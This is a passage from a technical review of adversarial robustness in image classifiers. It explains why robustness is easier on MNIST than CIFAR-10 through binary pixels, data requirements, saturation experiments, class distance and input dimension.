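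Rounding doesn't help in the Gaussian model, where the lower limit on the number of examples applies even to learners that round. The model's entries take continuous values, and many lie so close to any threshold that small changes push them across it. The two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker, but the amount of data they need for robustness differs by a factor of about √d. Good clean accuracy on a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many examples robustness would take.

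### Reading the formula against real images

Going from MNIST's 784 input values to CIFAR-10's 3,072 multiplies √d by 1.98. In the Gaussian model, this increase in dimension alone would roughly double the data needed at a fixed radius, or multiply it by 1.6 if the logarithm in the lower bound is included. That is a modest increase, given that the robust generalization gap is small on MNIST but about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

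Even the doubling depends on the assumption that the noise σ² grows with √d. The general lower limit is ε²σ² / (8 log d), which would not rise with dimension if two datasets had equally noisy pixels. The conventional radii are also a problem, because ε²√d is 2.52 for MNIST at 0.3 and 0.055 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Taken literally, the formula would mean that CIFAR-10 needs 46 times less data than MNIST.

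Schmidt and colleagues list reasons why the limit might not apply to real images. The noise in these images may be smaller than the model assumes. Also, the limit applies to learners that must work for nearly every possible θ, whereas a useful network only has to work for the patterns that occur in photographs. Convolutional layers already build in some knowledge of such patterns, and building in more might reduce the need for data. The model also treats all entries as independent given the class, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

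A more precise analysis of the same model gives dimension a smaller role relative to how distinct the classes are. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, express the result through an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, which measures how well separated the classes remain once the attacker has acted. The best achievable excess error, meaning error beyond that of the ideal classifier, is roughly proportional to e^(−r²/8) × d/n. At a fixed r, the larger dimension of CIFAR-10 would require 3.9 times as many examples. An increase in r from 4 to about 5.2 would cancel that entirely. (The dependence on d is steeper than √d because r is held constant here, while in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues it grows with d.)

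The extra examples need not all have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows this for the Gaussian model. Unlabelled examples reveal the line through θ and −θ, and one labelled example is enough to tell which point is which.

### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues next measured how robustness depends on the number of training images in real datasets. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They trained networks with PGD on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one, and attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD at several radii. For each subset size and attack radius, they kept the best result across training radii and network sizes, because they were studying the datasets rather than any particular network.

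On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took considerably more training images than reaching it without an attack. Only SVHN was large enough to show where accuracy levels off, and its clean accuracy did so with far fewer images than its adversarial accuracy. SVHN's classes are digits, as in MNIST, so the need for more data isn't limited to images of animals and vehicles.

These are adversarial accuracies, so they may be too high. A stronger search can lower the measured accuracy. On Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, it fell from 93.2% against a 40-step attack with one starting point to 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 starting points. An error of a few points wouldn't remove the large difference between clean and robust learning.

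The conclusion that CIFAR-10 may be too small is less certain. Shrinking a dataset shows that having fewer images hurts, but estimating how much additional images would help requires extrapolation. Later experiments, including some on Lipschitz networks, tested this by adding generated images.

### A fixed thresholding layer

The Bernoulli model suggests a more specific test. If MNIST is easy because rounding removes perturbations, then building something like rounding into a network should reduce the number of images it needs. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first convolutional layer with a fixed layer that computes two values for each pixel x:

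first value = ReLU(x − ε)

second value = ReLU(x − (1 − ε))

The next layer can round the pixel by computing the difference between the two values. Neither value is enough alone. The table shows this calculation for three MNIST pixels at ε = 0.3 and for one CIFAR-10 pixel value at 8/255, with thresholds set to match.

| Original pixel | Values the attacker can reach | First value | Second value | Difference |
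|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black (0) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, white (1) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | always 0.4 |
| MNIST, grey (0.5) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mid-tone (0.5) | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 to 0.50 |

For black and white pixels, the attack has no effect on the difference. For the grey pixel, the attacker controls the difference completely, but such pixels are rare in MNIST. For the CIFAR-10 pixel, the layer only subtracts a constant, so the perturbation passes through at full size.

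The experimental results matched this calculation. On MNIST, the thresholding layer significantly reduced the number of training images needed to reach a given adversarial accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, a network with this layer came close to the best robustness then known, even with ordinary training. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the fixed layer helped only by removing the need to learn them. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

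This is good evidence that near-binary pixels help on MNIST, but it can't establish how much of the gap they explain, because a layer's failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't show what would happen if CIFAR-10's pixels were binary. Ding and colleagues later tested this more directly by altering the pixel values themselves.

In principle, the benefit extends to certificates. Both outputs of the layer are constant for a black pixel, so the intervals that IBP passes on have zero width. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1. A single layer can therefore remove the perturbation from roughly four-fifths of an MNIST image before any interval grows. IBP is less precise for white pixels because it bounds the two outputs separately, so it would put their difference between 0.1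 and 0.7 instead of at exactly 0.4.

### Networks that learn to threshold

Adversarially trained MNIST networks seem to learn thresholding without having it built in. Schmidt and colleagues cite Madry and colleagues for evidence of thresholding filters in such networks, and conjecture that many successful MNIST defences rely on thresholding. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes the same pattern in a small network robust to L-infinity changes. Many of the 5-by-5 filters in the network's first layer have a single non-zero weight, so each output depends on one pixel, which the ReLU that follows thresholds.

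A learned threshold should fail soon after the radius exceeds the one used in training. The MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, trained at a radius of 0.3, does lose accuracy sharply at slightly larger radii. At 0.35, Eykholt and colleagues measured an adversarial accuracy of 34.88% for this network and 87.13% for an adversarially trained network that rounds its input first. Rounding also raised the adversarial accuracy of a network with no adversarial training from 0% to 74.64%.

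Such figures call for caution, because thresholds can defeat an attack without making the network robust. PGD follows the slope of the loss, and a rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so PGD may have no useful direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Madry and colleagues suspected that thresholding filters cause it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* found no consistent relationship between the number of such filters and either gradient masking or the network's final performance. The presence of these filters therefore doesn't show how much of a network's robustness comes from thresholding. The argument for pixels near 0 or 1 still holds, since no attack within the radius can push them across the threshold.

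### When the permitted change alters the digit

A simple MNIST model rounded its input, so it kept its answer under changes of up to 0.5, even when a person saw a different digit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

Robustness is harder to learn when an attack can leave less contrast between black and white pixels. At radius ε, an attacker can raise black pixels to ε and lower white ones to 1 − ε, reducing the difference between them from 1 to 1 − 2ε. The difference is 0.4 at a radius of 0.3 and 0.2 at a radius of 0.4. Above 0.5, as Madry and colleagues point out, the attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust.

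In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often changes within these radii alter the digit people see. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the test digit's pixels towards that image as far as the radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits mixed with ordinary ones, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

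| Radius | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21% figure is somewhat uncertain because Jacobsen and colleagues give it in a table in their earlier paper but report 14 of 100 images in the text.

Tramèr and colleagues then examined a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. It gave the program's images their original label 96% of the time, as a certified network should, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones.

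Robust training seems to make this failure more common. The stronger evidence is that agreement with people declined across a series of networks as the training radius increased from 0 to 0.4. A comparison at 0.3 is weaker evidence. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the successfully altered images and a PGD-trained network agreed on none, but there were only about 21 images, and in the earlier paper the undefended network also failed on all of them.

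Such over-robust networks can score well because MNIST contains almost no images that would reveal their errors. Its digits are centred, upright and cleanly drawn, so simple cues work better than they would on handwriting in general. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it still works after pixels change by 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this uniformity matters by letting the attacker rotate and shift each digit slightly before changing its pixels. Robust accuracy at large radii became harder to achieve, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network. Some of the robustness reported for MNIST at large radii therefore depends on standardised digits as well as on binary pixels.

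### What the objection means for MNIST scores

If a permitted change turns an image into a different digit, no classifier can be certified on the original and also classify the altered version correctly. With 21% of images open to such a change at a radius of 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most about 79%. Even at the lower figure of 14%, the limit would be 86%. The best network in CTBENCH certified 93.95%, so some of its certificates must cover images that people would label differently. At this radius, further gains in certified accuracy may make a network worse at reading digits.

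*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* proposes a more meaningful standard than the radius alone. A robust network should be fooled only by changes that are large and make sense to a person. Most successful attacks on the paper's own network moved the digit towards the point where it begins to look like a different one.

The objection seems to apply less to the usual CIFAR-10 radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10 and that changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. They suspect that some defences aimed at 32/255 are already too invariant, but 32/255 is four times the standard radius of 8/255.

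The objection therefore weakens MNIST's advantage in radius more than its advantage in certified accuracy. None of these studies showed that people change their labels at a radius of 0.1. The certified accuracy gap of at least 63 percentage points at 8/255 is based on MNIST certificates at that radius, so it still holds.

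## Changing only the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test directly whether nearly binary pixels make robustness easier to achieve, Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10's pixel values more like MNIST's, and MNIST's more like CIFAR-10's, while keeping the pictures recognizable. They trained new networks on each altered dataset and attacked them on test images altered in the same way. Because the attacker perturbs images that have already been altered, the alteration creates new datasets and does not defend networks on the original ones.

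### A reversible change can destroy robustness

If a change to the pixel values is reversible, a classifier can in principle undo it and classify unperturbed images exactly as accurately as before. Its robustness may still change completely, as an example from Ding and colleagues shows.

Suppose every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, and an image belongs to class 1 if its first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker with radius ε succeeds only if that pixel is within ε of 0.5, which is true of a fraction 2ε of the images, or 6.3% when ε is 8/255. Now rearrange the images reversibly so that class 1 contains those whose pixel values add up to more than d/2, where d is the number of values in an image. The attacker can now push all the pixels in the same direction, and succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the images. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, that is 92%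 at the same radius. The attack succeeds so often because the sum is typically about 16 away from the boundary, and the attacker can shift it by up to 96.

A perfect classifier exists in both cases, so clean accuracy gives no warning of the difference.

### Smoothing and saturation

Ding and colleagues made MNIST less binary by averaging each pixel with its neighbours in an s by s square, then keeping the brighter of the average and the original value. This smoothing leaves white strokes white but turns the black pixels beside them grey. With s = 3, a black pixel next to a long, straight stroke has three white pixels among the nine in its square, so its value becomes 0.33. An attacker with a radius of 0.3 can change that value to anything between 0.03 and 0.63, which lets them move it across a threshold of 0.5. The researchers also made a binarized MNIST by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

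For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each red, green and blue value away from the middle of the range:

new x = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

The level p sets the strength of the saturation. Level 2 leaves an image unchanged, lower levels pull values towards 0.5, and an infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1. For x = 0.6 at level 16, 2x − 1 is 0.2, and 0.2^(1/8) is 0.82. Halving that and adding 0.5 gives the new value, 0.91.

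| Original value | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 16 | Infinite level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

Two pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 in the original photograph differ by about six times the radius of 8/255, but at saturation level 16 they differ by 26 times the radius. The difference between pixels with original values of 0.6 and 0.9 shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08. Saturation therefore makes it harder for an attacker to move a pixel from the dark half of the range to the bright half, but easier to blur the differences between shades within each half.

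### A certified result on binarized MNIST

To compare certified robustness, Ding and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using the method from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). The method replaces each ReLU with a looser set of linear constraints and calculates its bound in a backward pass through a modified network.

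On binarized MNIST, the provable robust error was 3.00% (97.00% certified accuracy), and clean accuracy was 97.65%. The same method had a robust error of 37.70% on the original MNIST and an even higher one on CIFAR-10.

Ding and colleagues don't give a radius beside these figures, but in their training settings it rises to 0.3, so they probably tested at 0.3 too. The 37.70% result on the original MNIST fits that reading. It is far above the earlier provable error of 5.8% at a radius of 0.1, which Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) give in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*.

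Much of the 37.70% reflects a weak method. With newer training methods and a much larger network, Mao and colleagues certified 93.95% of the original MNIST test images at 0.3, an error of about 6%. Binary pixels allowed a small network with loose bounds to succeed, but they can't improve the best current methods on MNIST by anywhere near 35 percentage points, because so little error remains.

Binarized MNIST doesn't need certified training, because a classifier can remove the perturbation by rounding, as in the Bernoulli model. Standard training gave a clean accuracy of 98.5% on binarized MNIST, so rounding the pixels first would give a certified accuracy of 98.5% at 0.3, which is higher than the certified training achieved.

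### Adversarial training on smoothed digits

Most of the experiments used PGD training instead. For MNIST, Ding and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.3. The table gives percentages of test images.

| MNIST version | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Adversarial, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
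| Original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| Smoothed, s = 2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 93.0 |
| Smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| Smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |

The strongest smoothing lowered adversarial accuracy by 12 points and standard clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Grey borders around the strokes make the digits easier to attack without making them harder to read.

Adversarial accuracy fell on the training images too, from 99.3% on the original digits to 85.3% at the strongest smoothing, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be the reason. The network's size was part of the problem. Doubling the width of every layer raised adversarial accuracy on the test images from 83.1% to 86.9%, although doubling it again lowered accuracy to 83.8%. Binary digits needed far less capacity. A network one-eighth of the standard width still had an adversarial accuracy of 94.5% on them, compared with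 87.1% on the original digits.

### Adversarial training on saturated photographs

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a wide residual network and a radius of 8/255. The attack had only ten steps, so the adversarial accuracies may be somewhat too high. The second column of the table, which follows from the saturation formula, shows how many of the 256 possible brightness values an attacker can push across the middle of the range.

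| Saturation level | Values that can cross the middle | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Adversarial, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| 2 (original) | 16 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 0 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| 64 | 0 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| Infinite | 0 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Adversarial accuracy rose by 36 points between the original photographs and level 16, while the same networks lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy. (Ding and colleagues give 79.7% and 80.0% for around level 16 in their text, but their detailed results list those values for full saturation.) Networks with standard training lost only about two points up to level 16, so the photographs still contained nearly all the information needed to classify them. The loss grew at higher levels, reaching almost 15 points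 at full saturation.

At level 16, the attack left 98.4% of the network's predictions unchanged, whether right or wrong, compared with 43.6% on the original photographs. Nearly all the remaining errors were mistakes the network also made without the attack.

The robust generalization gap also shrank. On the original photographs, adversarial accuracy was 90.3% on the training images and 43.2% on the test images, a gap of 47 points. At level 16, where the pixels were nearly binary, the gap was about 20 points, almost the same as the gap in clean accuracy.

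### A certificate for saturated photographs

Adversarial accuracy levels off from about level 8, where the attacker can no longer push any pixel value across the middle of its range. A classifier that rounds its input will then always recover the fully saturated image. A network trained in the standard way classified 80.3% of the fully saturated test images correctly. Rounding the input before passing it to this network would therefore give a certified accuracy of 80.3% at 8/255 on every version from level 8 upwards. On the unaltered photographs, even SortNet certified only 40.39%.

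This certificate holds at any radius below 0.5 for the fully saturated version, so the two datasets can be compared at the same radius. At 0.3, certified accuracy would be 98.5% on binarized MNIST and 80.3% on binarized CIFAR-10. The remaining 18-point gap is entirely a difference in clean accuracy. These figures follow from Ding and colleagues' clean accuracies. They did not report the certificates themselves, because they excluded methods that remove perturbations before classification.

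The PGD-trained networks probably learned something similar on their own. Their clean accuracy at levels 8 and 16 was about 80%, much closer to what standard training achieved on fully saturated images than to the 93% it achieved at those levels. They seem to have ignored the shades within each half of the range, which an attacker can blur together, and relied on whether a value was dark or bright.

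### Rounding after the attack

Rounding the original photographs doesn't give the same benefit, because an attacker can change them before they are rounded. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the rounded images are the same as the fully saturated ones, and the adversarially trained network had a similar clean accuracy of 78.35%. But its adversarial accuracy at 8/255 was 38.32%, compared with 79.7% for the network that Ding and colleagues trained on images saturated beforehand. The two teams' different networks and attacks are unlikely to explain a 41-point gap.

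Rounding lowered Chen and colleagues' adversarial accuracy, which was 45.50% without it. In the original photographs, 16 of the 256 brightness values lie close enough to the middle for an attacker to flip their rounded values, and each flip turns a change of at most 8/255 into a change from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing each pixel with the nearest of up to 500 colours chosen to suit the dataset, but the best adversarial accuracy was only about 47%.

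Chen and colleagues certified MNIST images by listing every rounded image that an attacker could produce and running the network on each one. If an attacker can flip m pixels, there are 2^m images to check. This certified 96.43% of the test images at a radius of 0.1 but only 4.31% at 0.3. The figure at 0.3 is low mostly because of computing time, as 95.67% of the images had more than 2^25 rounded versions and were counted as uncertified. A typical MNIST image had about 2^47 possible versions, while a typical CIFAR-10 photograph with a palette of 300 colours had about 300^276.

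### Less room for the attacker

Saturation may help for a simpler reason, which is that pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1. An attacker can therefore change a mid-tone value in both directions but a black or white one in only one. For a fully binary image, this halves the permitted range of every value and reduces the volume of the permitted set by a factor of 2^d, where d is the number of values in the image.

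Ding and colleagues tested this idea by letting the attack move pixels outside the range from 0 to 1, which gives every image the same volume of allowed perturbations. If the smaller volume had protected the saturated photographs, their adversarial accuracy should have dropped sharply. On fully saturated CIFAR-10, it fell from 79.7% to 79.4%. The largest change was on binarized MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%, and no other dataset changed by more than 0.3 points.

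The volume measurements give a second reason to reject the idea. The average volume halved 2,988 times between the original photographs and full saturation. By saturation level 8 it had halved 123 times, or 4% of the total, but 96% of the eventual gain in adversarial accuracy had already occurred.

### The same class distance with different robustness

Saturation and binarization also move images of different classes further apart, which should make it harder for an attacker to turn one into another. Ding and colleagues calculated the L2 distance from each image to the nearest tenth of the images in all other classes, then averaged the lowest tenth of these distances within each class. The altered datasets with larger distances generally had higher adversarial accuracy. But the original MNIST was slightly more robust than the version smoothed with s = 2, even though its classes were closer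 together.

They then built datasets with equal class distances by reducing the contrast of the original and binarized digits:

new x = α(x − 0.5) + 0.5

They chose α to match the class distance of a smoothed version. If distance alone determined robustness, the adversarial accuracies in each row of this table would be equal.

| Class distance | Smoothed | Original, reduced contrast | Binarized, reduced contrast |
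|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 (s = 3) | 91.3 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| 7.01 (s = 4) | 90.3 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| 6.85 (s = 5) | 89.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 |

The binarized digits remained about seven to nine points more robust than the smoothed ones at the same distance. In the last row, α was 0.79, which puts black at 0.105 and white at 0.895. A change of 0.3 can raise black only to 0.405 and lower white only to 0.595, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. The smoothed digits have grey pixels that can cross the threshold. L2 distance adds up the differences over a whole image and doesn't measure whether an attacker can push any particular pixel across the threshold.

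This check rules out distance as a complete explanation, but only for versions of MNIST. Larger distances could still account for part of the gain on CIFAR-10.

### Contrast relative to the radius

The radius stayed at 8/255 throughout the saturation experiment while many differences between pixels grew, so the attack became weaker in relative terms. In Mao and colleagues' results on unaltered photographs, the adversarial accuracy of PGD-trained networks was about 36 points higher at 2/255 than at 8/255, the same gain as from saturating to level 16. The close match is partly luck, since the networks and attacks differ, but a change in relative contrast can clearly produce an effect of this size.

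The experiment therefore shows only that a network can be far more robust on the same photographs when dark and bright values are far apart compared with the radius. MNIST has that property at a radius of 0.3, but CIFAR-10 lacks it even at 8/255. The experiment does not establish that binary pixels account for 36 points of the gap between the original datasets.

Much milder changes also affect robustness. Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction, a standard exposure adjustment that replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. They used values of γ from 0.6, which brightens a photograph, to 1.4, which darkens it. Clean accuracy under standard training hardly changed, but both clean and adversarial accuracy under PGD training varied considerably. Gamma correction also changes contrast. Two dark pixels with values of 0.1 and 0.2 differ by 0.13 after correction with γ = 0.6, but by only 0.07 with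 γ = 1.4. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 thus depends partly on how cameras and image software rendered the scenes. Ding and colleagues saw a similar dependence on pixel values when they reduced photographs of clothing to their edges.

### Binary pixels and the need for data

In the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, robustness requires no extra data because the pixels are binary. Ding and colleagues tested how far this holds for images by training on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full training sets. Adversarial accuracy on test images stopped improving at about 27,000 training images for the MNIST versions, but was still rising at the full 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 versions.

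Binarized MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 also responded differently to more data, although every pixel in both is exactly 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open, but the clean accuracies suggest one. An attack causes almost no additional errors on fully saturated photographs, so any improvement has to come from recognising the objects better. Binary pixels can remove the added difficulty of robustness, but a network still needs enough examples to tell a cat from a dog.

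### Later work

Later papers treat the sensitivity to pixel values as established. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites it as critical, and Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) include it in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how data affects robustness. Xiong and colleagues write that the altered datasets kept their standard accuracy, which is true of the smoothed digits but not of CIFAR-10 beyond level 16. Neither paper mentions anyone repeating the saturation experiment, and nobody appears to have run it with IBP-based training. Rounding guarantees 80.3% on saturated photographs, but it is therefore unknown how much of that a certified training method would reach without a rounding step.

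## Changing only the size of the images

Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but not their size. The opposite experiment is to keep the pictures and change how many values they contain. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values and an MNIST digit has 784, and some researchers suspect that classifiers are fundamentally harder to defend when the input dimension is higher. Five studies examine this by copying pixels, adding blank borders or resizing photographs.

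### Concentration of measure

The theoretical argument for this suspicion is based on concentration of measure. In high dimensions, most points of a spread-out distribution lie close to any boundary that splits it into large parts.

On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip reaching a tenth of a radius south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, a half-sphere plus the same strip covers at least 98.7%, and in 3,072 dimensions it leaves out less than one part in seven million. Any other region that covers half the sphere grows at least as much when extended by the same distance, so a classifier can't avoid the effect by changing the shape of its boundary.

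Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, whose values between 0 and 1 form a d-dimensional cube. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube. A random image of that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

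Here U is the highest probability density of the class, compared with images spread evenly over the whole cube. (The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π.)

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 98.6% of images are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an error. That distance doesn't depend on d, so it gets smaller relative to the typical distance between images as d grows. Two random points in the cube are typically about 11 apart with 784 values and 23 apart with 3,072. A change of length 1, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by 0.036 with 784 values and 0.018 with 3,072.

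The result is much weaker for the L-infinity norm, in which radii are below 1. For the same two classes, a tighter form of the bound guarantees only that an attacker with a radius of 8/255 succeeds on at least 6.3% of images, whatever their size. A guarantee that covers all classes can't be much higher, because the attacker also succeeds on 6.3% of images in the example from Ding and colleagues where a single pixel determines the class.

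The bound also depends heavily on U, which can grow with the number of values. If each value in a class covers only 90% of the range from 0 to 1, U is (1/0.9)^d, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 5.0 for 784 values or 10.1 for 3,072. Both distances amount to a change of about 0.18 per value, so the larger dimension no longer makes any difference. Real images occupy a far smaller part of the cube than this.

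### Enlarged MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. With 2-by-2 blocks, a 28-by-28 digit becomes a 56-by-56 image with 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph has. Networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals.

The enlarged digits are nevertheless no harder to classify robustly. A classifier for them can average each block of pixels and pass the result to a classifier for the original digits. Averaging at least halves the L2 size of any perturbation, so the enlarged digits allow at least twice the L2 robustness of the originals.

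Enlarging the digits can't more than double the best achievable L2 radius, because a classifier for the original digits can copy each pixel four times and then use any classifier for the enlarged ones. Copying turns a perturbation of L2 size ε into one of size 2ε. The best achievable L2 radius therefore exactly doubles, as does the L2 length of the images. In the L-infinity norm, copying doesn't change the size of a perturbation and averaging can't increase it, so the best achievable radius stays the same.

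Adversarial training achieved this scaling in practice. The L2 perturbation needed to fool adversarially trained networks doubled when the digits were enlarged from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112. Robust classifiers were still possible on the larger images, but ordinary training had failed to find them.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that each adversarially trained network changed abruptly from robust to vulnerable beyond a critical perturbation size. They suspect that such networks operate near the fundamental limit for MNIST. The abrupt change is weak evidence for this, since the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues also lost accuracy sharply just beyond the radius it was trained on.

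The 56-by-56 digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs have the same number of classes and almost the same number of values, but networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The number of values therefore can't explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it largely to the greater complexity of the photographs, which are less concentrated in small regions of the cube. However, their experiment doesn't isolate complexity, because colour and pixel values also differ.

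### Why vulnerability grows with the square root of dimension

If larger images don't reduce the achievable robustness, the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) traced this vulnerability to the networks' random initial weights.

Consider a single linear unit that reads the whole image:

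output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Standard practice is to draw each weight at random with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, which keeps the output at about the same size regardless of d. A typical weight therefore has a magnitude of about 1/√d. If the weights follow a bell curve, their average absolute value is about 0.8/√d.

As in the Gaussian model, an attacker with an L-infinity radius of ε can make the changes to all the pixels add up:

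change in output = ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) ≈ ε × d × 0.8/√d = 0.8ε√d

The next table gives the result for ε = 8/255 and the typical effect of randomly raising or lowering each pixel by that amount.

| Input values | Typical weight | Change from random noise | Change from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.036 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 2.78 |

Random changes mostly cancel, so their effect doesn't grow with the number of values, while the effect of the attack doubles whenever that number quadruples. To prevent this growth, the weights would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d instead of 1/√d, but starting weights that small would make the signal fade from layer to layer, and a deep network would be impossible to train.

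Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of their design. The proof covers perturbations small enough that the loss changes almost linearly. It doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

Enlarging the images gives the network excess weight at initialization, which training has to correct. Suppose a network gives a pixel the weight w, and 2-by-2 copying replaces that pixel with four identical ones. Giving each copy a weight of w/4 leaves both the output and the effect of the attack unchanged. But random initialization at the larger size only halves the typical weight, so the four copies together have twice the total weight of the original pixel, and the attacker can use all of it.

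### Training that removes the dependence

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, using PGD training of various strengths. The test attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.08% of its range (about 0.2/255), a fortieth of the usual 8/255.

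With ordinary training or weak adversarial training, the slope of the loss still grew with √d, and vulnerability increased with it. Stronger PGD training reduced the dependence on image size and eventually removed it. Clean accuracy hardly changed until the dependence had nearly gone, and then it started to fall.

Adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if the images had first been shrunk back to 32 by 32 before PGD training. This agrees with the results on enlarged MNIST, although the attack was too weak to show directly what happens at 8/255.

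PGD training has this effect because, for small perturbations, it amounts to penalising steep slopes in the loss. Averaging layers also reduce the slopes, because an average over m values gives each a weight of 1/m, smaller than the typical random weight of 1/√m. In networks for CIFAR-10, average pooling gave better robustness than max-pooling or strided convolutions, which shrink the image by skipping positions. Clean accuracy was very similar, but the gain in robustness was smaller than the theory predicted.

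During training, the slopes decreased on the training images but increased on the test images, and this difference grew with √d. Larger images may therefore widen the robust generalization gap even when a robust solution exists.

### Resized and padded images under ordinary training

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels instead of copying them. The study trained convolutional networks in the ordinary way and applied several attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation. It attacked only images the network had classified correctly, to separate robustness from clean accuracy.

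Robustness generally declined on all three datasets as the images grew. Networks were also less robust on very small images, except under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks overfit at these sizes, since clean accuracy fell too. Shrinking an image removes detail, so reducing the number of values doesn't always improve robustness.

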